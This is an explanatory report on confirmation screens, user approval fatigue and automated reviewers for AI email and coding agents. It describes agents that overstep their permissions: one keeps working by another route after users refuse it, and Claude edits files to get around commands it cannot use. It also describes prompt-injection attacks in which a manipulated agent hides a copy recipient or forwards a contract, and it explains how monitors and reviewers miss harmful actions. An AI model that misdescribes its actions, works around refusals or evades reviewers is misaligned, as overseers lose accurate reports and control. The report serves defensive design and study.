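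These figures depend on the recorder seeing everything. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. An email assistant connected to several companies' services could easily have similar gaps in its record. A monitor that misses a violation may be worse than no monitor if the screen then presents an incomplete account as complete. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement to link to the events behind it and every gap in the record to be marked. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

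### Why the model shouldn't write the screen

An attacker who has manipulated the model also controls what it writes for the user. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The manipulated agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address and leaves that recipient out of its otherwise truthful description of the email. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers, and all of them approved the request when they saw the agent's description but refused it when ordinary code built the screen from the tool call, with both recipients in the title.

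Across 23 such attacks, the models refused 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the code-written screen. No people took part, so the percentages don't measure how often human users would catch these attacks. But even an attentive user can't object to a hidden copy if the screen doesn't mention its recipient.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the code-written screen, and none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. Still, a screen that reveals more gives people more to object to, including things that don't matter.

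Leaving out details can also cause harm. European payment rules require the customer to see the amount and the payee, and any change to either cancels the authorization. That works reasonably well for a bank transfer, but an email can do harm through its text, its attachments or an extra recipient. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, 20% of attacks got through when the screen showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed every detail. The researchers assumed the rates at which the simulated approver missed differences, so the direction of this result is more informative than its size.

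It is less clear whether the screen should show the agent's explanation at all. Kodathala and colleagues put it in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. With a simulated approver who believes whatever the agent writes, 54% of attacks succeeded on the code-written screen with the explanation, the same share as with the agent's description alone. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%, but the 15 language models did about equally well with and without it. Until someone tests this on people, leaving the explanation out seems safer when the exact details are easy to understand.

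Explanations are useful in software development, where the commands a user is asked to approve are often hard to understand. A case study in the IMDA framework describes CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language. In the example, it tells the user that a dense line of code will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. The explanation is the agent's own account, so a manipulated agent might be able to misdescribe the command. Labels supplied with a tool have a similar weakness. Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat a tool's description of its own behavior as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

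A confirmation screen can also describe an action accurately without revealing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, describes an approval request for an ordinary command that builds a program. A malicious component in the project would secretly read the user's private login key, but nothing in the command shows this. The paper's solution is a file system that holds the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so that users can judge what the agent did instead of predicting what it will do. Email assistants can already do something similar by showing the finished draft, with its recipients and attachments, before sending it.

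Developers who want a good confirmation screen mostly have to build it themselves. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for running agents and found that those that pass along the structured details of a call leave the display to the developer. They also confirmed that the action a user approves can differ from the action the software executes, so the application has to ask again if any detail changes.

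### A poor screen and a good one

The table shows two confirmation screens for the forwarded contract in the unread-mail example. The model wrote the poor one, while ordinary code filled in the good one from the tool call, the user's request and the mailbox.

| Part of the screen | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Finish processing your inbox? | Forward an email with your signed contract? |
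| Your request | Not shown | "Summarize my nine unread emails" |
| Recipient | A supplier contact | The full address, marked "You have never written to this address" |
| Content | The requested document | The complete message, with the contract attached and ready to open |
| Earlier steps | Not shown | The assistant read nine emails, then proposed this forward |
| Can you undo it? | Not shown | No, you cannot take back a sent email |
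| Buttons | Continue, Cancel | Forward, Don't forward, Don't send this contract to anyone |

The user in this example never set an explicit limit like "summary totals only", but quoting her request shows the mismatch just as well, since she asked for a summary and the assistant proposes sending a contract. The good screen doesn't present the ninth email as the cause of the proposal, because the code records only that the assistant read that email before proposing the forward.

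The confirmation screen has to show its details without a click. A ChatGPT user who approves an email without opening "Details" decides from a short description. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the group that decided from a short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions.

The line about undoing the action follows a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners consider whether they can undo an action as well as what type of action it is. The third button addresses a problem that one of their interviewees described. After the interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, which left the interviewee unsure whether it still respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the user presses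 only "Don't forward", a manipulated assistant might next try to share the contract through a link. "Don't send this contract to anyone" would also block that attempt, but only if the application enforces the choice in code and can recognize the contract under another file name.

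## How often people catch a harmful request

A good confirmation screen helps only if the user reads it. Almost everything an assistant asks about is harmless, so approving without reading is nearly always the right choice and easily becomes a habit. The result is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes to constantly clicking "approve". Users may also approve without reading out of habit, boredom or pressure from a deadline rather than tiredness, and a record of approvals isn't enough to tell which.

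### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study, where they received requests to approve commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

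The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who got past 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue that built up during the session can explain only a small part of these approvals. Some testers may have formed a habit of approving requests in earlier work with coding assistants, and others may have been thinking about their code.

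With this many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. There are bigger doubts about the test itself. Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure, since the same post announced that Claude Code, its coding assistant, would by default send tool calls to an automated reviewer instead of asking the user. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, still accepts that people won't behave safely if they have to click "OK" every few steps. He is more skeptical of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation of them.

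The testers also had nothing of their own to lose if a command wiped the test environment, and they may have assumed that the organizers had made everything safe. People working on their own files have more reason to be careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they may have felt less pressure than someone with a deadline. It is hard to tell whether 13.6% underestimates or overestimates the rate in ordinary coding work.

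The tendency to approve commands without looking probably carries over to email, but there is little reason to expect the same percentage. A dangerous command can be a dense line of symbols, while most people can understand a request to forward a contract to a particular address, provided they look at the address.

### Why people reject plans but not requests

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These rates are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem, because if one request in a thousand were harmful, a user who refused every harmful request and nothing else would still approve 99.9%. We can't tell from the approval rate how many harmful requests got through unless someone also counts the harmful ones, as the experiment did.

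Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual permission requests. They mostly have ordinary reasons, such as wanting a different approach, so this figure also doesn't measure how often they catch harmful requests. The contrast does suggest that the same users are willing to read and object when the question is about their goals. Plans also come up less often than permission requests, and at a point where changing course is easy.

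This is a reason to ask less often and about larger decisions. Suppose an assistant sorting an inbox is about to archive 150 newsletters, draft six replies and forward one contract. If it asks about every step, the forward is one of 157 requests. A single list would let the user make one decision and see the forward alongside the other actions. The forward should still have its own line, with the recipient's full address, because a user could easily overlook it among 157 items.

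In the unread-mail example, the assistant makes its plan before it reads the ninth email, so the plan wouldn't include forwarding a contract. Approving the plan protects the user only if ordinary code then holds back any call that isn't in it. Otherwise the attacker can still change what the assistant does after she approves the plan.

Larger decisions also take more work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people reviewed an agent's finished code instead of its individual steps. Some of the code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A useful review takes longer, so combining many small requests into one review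 may save less time than it seems to. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result.

Users who find permission requests tiresome often remove them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. That rise could reflect growing trust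 as well as fatigue.

Zhong and colleagues judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of the 105, the software had approved the action automatically, in many cases because the user had turned off confirmation requests to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. Public reports describe only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to measure how risky automatic approval is, but they do show that a product can have a confirmation step the user never sees. The same can happen to an email user who chooses ChatGPT's "Allow all actions" or turns off Claude's approval requirement.

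### A simulated day of email and travel

Yan's August 2026 study is especially relevant to email because its participants came from outside the software industry, and coders are a poor guide to everyone else. Yan, who also built the permission program that labels tools by their consequences, recruited people in the United States and analyzed the decisions of 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting mail, booking a ride to the airport and messaging a roommate. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget nobody had requested.

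Each participant used one of three systems. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. In the third, participants wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of Yan's four categories of consequence, such as deletion, before the day began. Any action outside these categories ran automatically.

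People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, compared with 53.9% with the automated reviewer and 39.6% (97 of 245) with self-written rules. Those who decided on every action also allowed 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required, and took about eight seconds per decision.

Yan had generated the automated reviewer's decisions beforehand, so they were the same for every participant. The reviewer allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the user, including all seven that were overreach. Participants approved 46% of the overreach.

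The table gives the share of participants who approved each overreach action when the system asked them.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
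| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, but a traveler may be glad to have the assistant call the airport. Excluding the phone call, people who decided on every action blocked 68% of the overreach, and those with the automated reviewer blocked 60%. The deletion and the public post are better tests, because the user can't recover the deleted timesheet and strangers may learn from the post that nobody is home. Among people who decided on every action, about one in three still approved the deletion and one in five approved the post.

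The automated reviewer cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but people didn't block more overreach. This is only weak evidence against asking less often, because the session took about eleven minutes and 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

#### Why "ask" didn't help

Self-written rules let people set limits before any particular request arrives, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until later, and people then often approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this system, users had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let the other 15 through.

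The categories were part of the problem. A "never" rule for deletion would have stopped the assistant from deleting the timesheet, but also from throwing away a promotional email as instructed. But the categories don't fully explain people's choices. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing people wanted, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what would come up that day, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

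The approval rates in the right-hand column are high partly because they leave out the most cautious people. Someone who had ruled out access to private information never received a request to read messages. Counting these people, there were 35 participants with rules, of whom 17 approved reading the messages and two had allowed it in advance, so the assistant read them in 19 cases, or 54%. The figure was 35% among people who decided on every action, so the missing people explain only some of the gap. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel that the remaining requests were safer, though Yan's data can't test this.

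People didn't always stick to their earlier preferences either. Before the simulated day, Yan asked all participants about similar situations. People with self-written rules later faced 56 requests for actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. The wording may have contributed. The earlier question described deleting an old record "that you didn't ask it to touch", while the later request named only the timesheet and the deletion. Quoting the user's original request, as the good screen for the forwarded contract does, would show users that they hadn't asked for the deletion.

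#### How far to trust these results

Yan at first assigned participants to the three systems at random, but the group with self-written rules came out small. All later recruits joined that group and made up 19 of its 35 members. Because later recruits could differ from earlier ones, Yan repeated the analysis with only the randomly assigned participants. In that smaller sample, people with self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action, similar to the 20-point gap in the full sample. Their disadvantage compared with the automated reviewer is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

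A more important limit for email security is that Yan's assistant overreached without an attacker, and the requests described each action honestly and in plain language. An attacker can choose an action that looks like part of the task, such as sending a file to a familiar colleague, and people might catch fewer of those. They might catch more than in Yan's study if the action were plainly sinister, because forwarding a contract to a stranger is much harder to accept than travel insurance. As in Anthropic's study, the participants had no money or data of their own at risk.

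### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues studied how people decide under real working conditions through 18 interviews between June and August 2026 and a follow-up survey. Many practitioners save their attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete something or to gain wider system privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds said they are less likely to approve an action that doesn't match the task.

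This strategy is sensible for someone with dozens of requests to answer, but it only works if the user can notice a risky request at a glance. The invoice file in the study by Hossain and colleagues had an ordinary name and an approved recipient, so a user sorting requests this quickly would treat it as safe. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was supposed to be clear, which suggests that many people don't even glance at each request.

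About a third of the practitioners also said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approve requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Another had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third interviewee recalled having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. Only the second account clearly describes fatigue from repetition. The third interviewee had decided that the deadline mattered more, and a better-designed screen might not have changed that.

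These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the share of people who have become less careful is probably an underestimate. The volunteers may also have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users. Of the survey respondents, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. People who have already connected an assistant to their inbox are presumably more trusting and may check its requests less.

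Given the interviews, it is risky for a product to learn from a user's past approvals. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should be able to share in various situations, and built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. They found that people often grant too much or too little access, so a model that predicts their choices accurately may still grant the wrong access. Salerno and colleagues add that a repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a preference. A product that learned from such approvals would permanently allow access that the user had approved in a moment of inattention.

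Yan suggests a more cautious version, in which the product detects repeated approvals for one recipient and offers a rule for that recipient alone. The user has to confirm the rule, and messages to new recipients still need approval. This would reduce the number of requests without relying completely on past approvals. A tired user may confirm the rule without reading it, but a mistake would affect only one known recipient.

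### Why the catch rates differ so much

People caught 13.6% of the harmful requests in one experiment and 59.6% in another. Related studies found both higher and lower rates. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails into phishing and legitimate, and recognized 74.7% of the phishing emails. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people were given ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had manipulated, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

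| What people were doing | Harmful cases among the rest | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Working with a manipulated agent, with no request that pointed to the harm | One attack in each task | 8.6% |
| Coding, while approving an assistant's commands | One command in each session | 13.6% |
| Supervising an assistant's simulated day and deciding on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Judging an agent's proposed actions from a short description | 6 of 12 actions | 45.0% |
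| Judging the same actions on a screen that stated the combined consequence | 6 of 12 actions | 75.8% |
| Sorting emails into phishing and legitimate | Many of 146 emails | 74.7% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the researchers defined "harmful" and "caught" differently. Even so, the differences have several likely causes.

The studies differ first in how often anything harmful appears. Someone who approved every action in the study by Hossain and colleagues would have been wrong half the time, and participants had reason to suspect this after a few decisions. In Anthropic's study, the same person would have been wrong only once per session. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Real attacks on a mailbox are rarer still, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic on this point.

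People also do better when checking is their main job. The participants who sorted emails had nothing else to do, and Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish some coding, and the requests interrupted them. The user who wants a summary of nine emails is in much the same position. She asked for the summary to avoid reading the mail closely, and a request for approval delays it.

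The wording and layout of the request also matter. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of the assistant's proposed actions, while Anthropic's saw computer commands. Hossain and colleagues found a gain with their clearest screen, which rarity and motivation can't explain because every group judged the same actions. But half of those actions were unsafe and the participants' task was to judge them, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain among hundreds of routine requests.

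A recent problem may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if alertness fades that quickly, an email user who refuses a suspicious request may not be any more careful a few days later.

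None of these experiments placed an attacker's request to send an email among routine requests in a working mailbox, so any figure for email assistants is a guess. An assistant that asks for approval to archive each newsletter will probably get the kind of attention Anthropic's testers gave. One that asks only before it writes to a new recipient or permanently deletes something gives its user fewer requests and a better reason to read each one. Harmful requests will be rare in either case, and classifiers that filter out most malicious emails make them rarer still, so users have even less reason to expect the few that get through.

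## Having software review actions so that people are asked less

An assistant has to stop asking about newsletters to save the user's attention for the forwarded contract. The actions it no longer asks about then need another safeguard. Developers can confine the agent so that its mistakes do little damage, or arrange its work so that strangers' text influences fewer risky actions. They can also add an *automated reviewer*, a separate model or set of rules that allows each proposed action, blocks it, or refers it to the user. Most of the evidence on confinement and automated reviewers comes from coding assistants.

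### Confining the agent

Claude Code can run commands in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the sandbox isolates commands from the network and other files, and Claude can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. A bad command can do little damage outside that folder, so Claude Code can run many commands without asking. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer permission requests with the sandbox. That figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining 16% more carefully.

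Email is harder to confine than coding, because much of a coding task happens inside one folder, while a reply affects other people as soon as it is sent. An inbox assistant that had functions for reading, labelling and drafting, but none for sending, couldn't forward the contract, whatever the ninth email said. But it also couldn't send the replies many users want, and it could still give a false invoice amount. Even for coding, Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. In response to Anthropic's August results, Willison nevertheless resolved to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

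### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed an agent called Prudentia whose planning model reads strangers' text as late as possible, if at all, because under taint tracking every sensitive call after that needs approval. It works like this:

1. When a tool returns an email, ordinary code stores the text under a label, and the model that plans the work receives only the label.
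2. The planning model can pass the labelled text to a tool, or to a second model that works in isolation, for example to summarize it.
3. If the planning model needs to read the text itself, it first has to write down why, and which calls it intends to make afterwards.
4. It then either asks the user to vouch for the text or reads it without asking. If the user vouches for it, later calls can go ahead without approval. Otherwise, each sensitive call needs one.

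In the unread-mail example, the isolated model could write the summary, and the planning model could deliver it without reading any of the emails. The hidden instruction to forward the contract would never reach the model that can forward it. A hidden instruction could still corrupt the summary, so this method doesn't prevent the false invoice amount either.

Vouching helps when the user wants the assistant to act on an email. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email listing ten to-do items, each of which needs a sensitive call. The user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten calls.

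The researchers tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which the agent reads emails, files and web pages. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Simple taint tracking reduced this to 32.4, and an earlier system called FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model, reduced it to 18.8. Prudentia needed about 17, about a third as many as the agent that always asked. Its advantage over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals there and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

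On a second collection, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and every attack failed, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the tasks suited this method unusually well, because the agent had to upvote a post or add a comment and didn't need to read anything a stranger had written to know how. AgentDojo may also be too easy. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or its permissions partway through, which an assistant working through a real inbox would often have to do.

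Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants, counting the calls that would have needed approval and assuming that users would approve the legitimate ones and refuse the malicious ones. Each decision also matters more when the user vouches for a whole email. If she vouches for the ninth email after reading only its visible text, she also vouches for the hidden instructions, and the assistant can then forward the contract without asking. A request to vouch for an email should therefore show exactly the text that the model will read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of that screen to later work. They also warn that their method replaces approval only as a defence against attacks. An assistant that misunderstands which invoices are "old" can still delete the wrong ones.

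### How Claude's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer can cover mistakes as well as attacks. The best-documented one is *auto mode*, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026 and made the default for most individual users in August. It checks what Claude reads and also what Claude does. When a tool returns outside content, a detector scans it for attempts to take over the agent and, if it finds one, adds a warning for Claude to the result. Anthropic describes the check on Claude's own actions roughly as follows:

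1. Ordinary code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends rules so broad that they would let any program run.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo these with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. A reviewing model examines everything else, including typed commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the answer is to block, it considers the action again with written reasoning.
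4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, the session ends.

In Anthropic's March tests, the second look in step 3 cut the share of ordinary actions that the reviewer blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that it let through from 6.6% to 17%.

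#### What the reviewer receives

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else Claude writes, so that a manipulated or overconfident agent's reasoning can't influence the review. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker's text enters through them. In the unread-mail example, the reviewer would receive a request for a summary, some calls that fetch mail, and a call that forwards a contract to an address the user never mentioned. The last call doesn't fit the request, and the reviewer can detect this without seeing the ninth email.

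Withholding tool results from the reviewer also limits what it can check. If Claude cancels a computing job by its number, the reviewer can't check whether the number came from a search result or Claude made it up. The problem could be worse for email. A call to trash a message may contain only the message's identification number, so the reviewer couldn't tell whether the message was a newsletter or a contract.

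Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer Claude's messages and the tool results, which made it worse at catching overreach. When shown only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the least overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

#### Rules and absolute refusals

The reviewer has more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on things the agent has no reason to trust, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. By default, it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, though users can add their organization's services. A short list of exceptions covers routine steps, such as installing packages the project already lists.

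The reviewer is also instructed to read the user's permission narrowly. If a user says "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the code), this doesn't authorize Claude to delete a batch of them from a shared server. Anything Claude chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it.

By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies", actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. One is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Email would need a subtler version of this rule, since much email is meant to send private information to someone outside. The coding rules already include something similar. The reviewer now checks whether uploaded code is going to a public, private or trusted destination before deciding.

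### Why the test results range from 0% to 81%

Published miss rates for auto mode vary widely depending on the harmful actions in the test. The tests in the table mostly used coding or system administration tasks, though Trajectory Labs' tests also had the agents work in a web browser.

| Test | Harmful actions that got through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from Trajectory Labs, July 2026 | 0 of 720 attempts | Not reported |
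| Artificial data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% of 1,000 | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Real overreach by Claude, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of the same ordinary calls |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the reviewer examined | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

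The figure for dangerous commands comes from the experiment in which testers refused only 13.6% of them. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer had allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A hurried user would therefore catch few of the software's mistakes. Unlike the testers, the reviewer caught about the same share late in a session as early on.

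Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the reviewer, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Among those unseen attacks, it caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on. If the reviewer had missed 12% of the unseen attacks before, it would now miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unseen attacks.

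#### Flagged sessions from real users

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A very harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

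This comparison is less convincing than the experiment with testers. Users choose their mode, and some may choose manual approval because their work is risky. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If the systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode looks safer without preventing any more harm. Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode.

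#### The injection tests by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused harm such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, when Codex used its own automated reviewer.

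We can learn little about Anthropic's reviewer from these results, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all permission checks switched off. The models' own resistance explains nearly the whole result. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer can help. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, more than three times as many as with the reviewer.

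Some risk may remain even though no attack succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true rate for attacks like these would probably be below 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario resemble each other, and if we count only the 72 scenarios, a rate of up to about 4% would be consistent with the data. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a determined attacker would adapt them to the current model and its reviewer. The test used a specially built connection to the browser and left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser products. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in late August the security researcher Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs.

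#### Overreach and vague requests

The 52 cases of real overreach came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

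Ji and colleagues built a harder test of this weakness, called AmPermBench. It consists of 128 requests to delete, cancel or restart things, many of them vague, in simulated systems that contain both the right target and very similar wrong ones. For example, a user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the list also contains other people's jobs and jobs for other tickets. The researchers ran the requests in April 2026 and judged each of Claude's 253 attempts to change something.

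Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions. 51 of those it allowed were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer never examines. When Claude couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored files instead. The reviewer also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that it did examine. Auto mode only slightly raised the share of tasks that Claude completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%.

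Ji and colleagues say their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases near the limits of the user's permission. They used one model and artificial environments, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. A language model judged the actions, but a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment.

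Ordinary requests about email are often ambiguous in the same way. A user might ask an assistant to "delete the old messages from Anna" when two Annas write to her, or when one of the messages has a lease attached. The reviewer would have to know what is in the mailbox to catch the mistake, but auto mode withholds that information to protect the reviewer from attackers. The exemption for file edits would also make less sense in a mailbox, since changes there usually have no version history.

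### Judging an action by its effects

Some harmful actions look harmless even to a reviewer who knows what the user wants. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on coding tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. In one case, the user wanted to deploy a project with a certain program. Auto mode let the agent run it, and the program also erased a source file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% when the agent ran without any approval. They used Anthropic's software and rules but a reviewing model from OpenAI and an agent from a third company, so these figures don't measure how Anthropic's own models perform.

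Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. It then gives the reviewer a short report on which files the command changed, what secrets it read and where it tried to connect. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, with the same models, harm in these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a separate set of 682 coding tasks, where the harm was less often hidden in a tool, it fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

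The report of effects also prevented needless blocks. In the researchers' own test setup, some harmless tasks looked identical to dangerous ones, and the reviewing model couldn't reliably tell them apart without the report. The same model blocked 61.8% of these harmless tasks without the report and 1.0% with it.

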